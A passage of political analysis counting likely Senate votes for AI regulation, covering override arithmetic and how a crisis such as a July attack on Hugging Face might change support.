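A stronger bill would keep the Democrats and probably Hawley, but it would need three more Republicans. Murkowski is perhaps the most likely to support it because she has already opposed the industry on a difficult vote. The other two would have to come from senators who have so far supported regulating only children's chatbots.

An override looks out of reach for now. Even if all eight senators voted to override a veto, they would be three short of the 11 needed, and it is hard to imagine Thune leading a revolt against a Republican president over AI. A senator who voted for cloture could also still side with Trump after a veto, because voting to end debate is a much smaller commitment than voting to override.

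A serious incident could change these numbers. Solender notes that Congress is most likely to pass major bipartisan laws around crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack. But President Biden signed all three, so they needed only enough Republicans to end debate. The July attack on Hugging Face led to new bills and hearings, but Trump dismissed the warnings that followed and the House left for recess on schedule.
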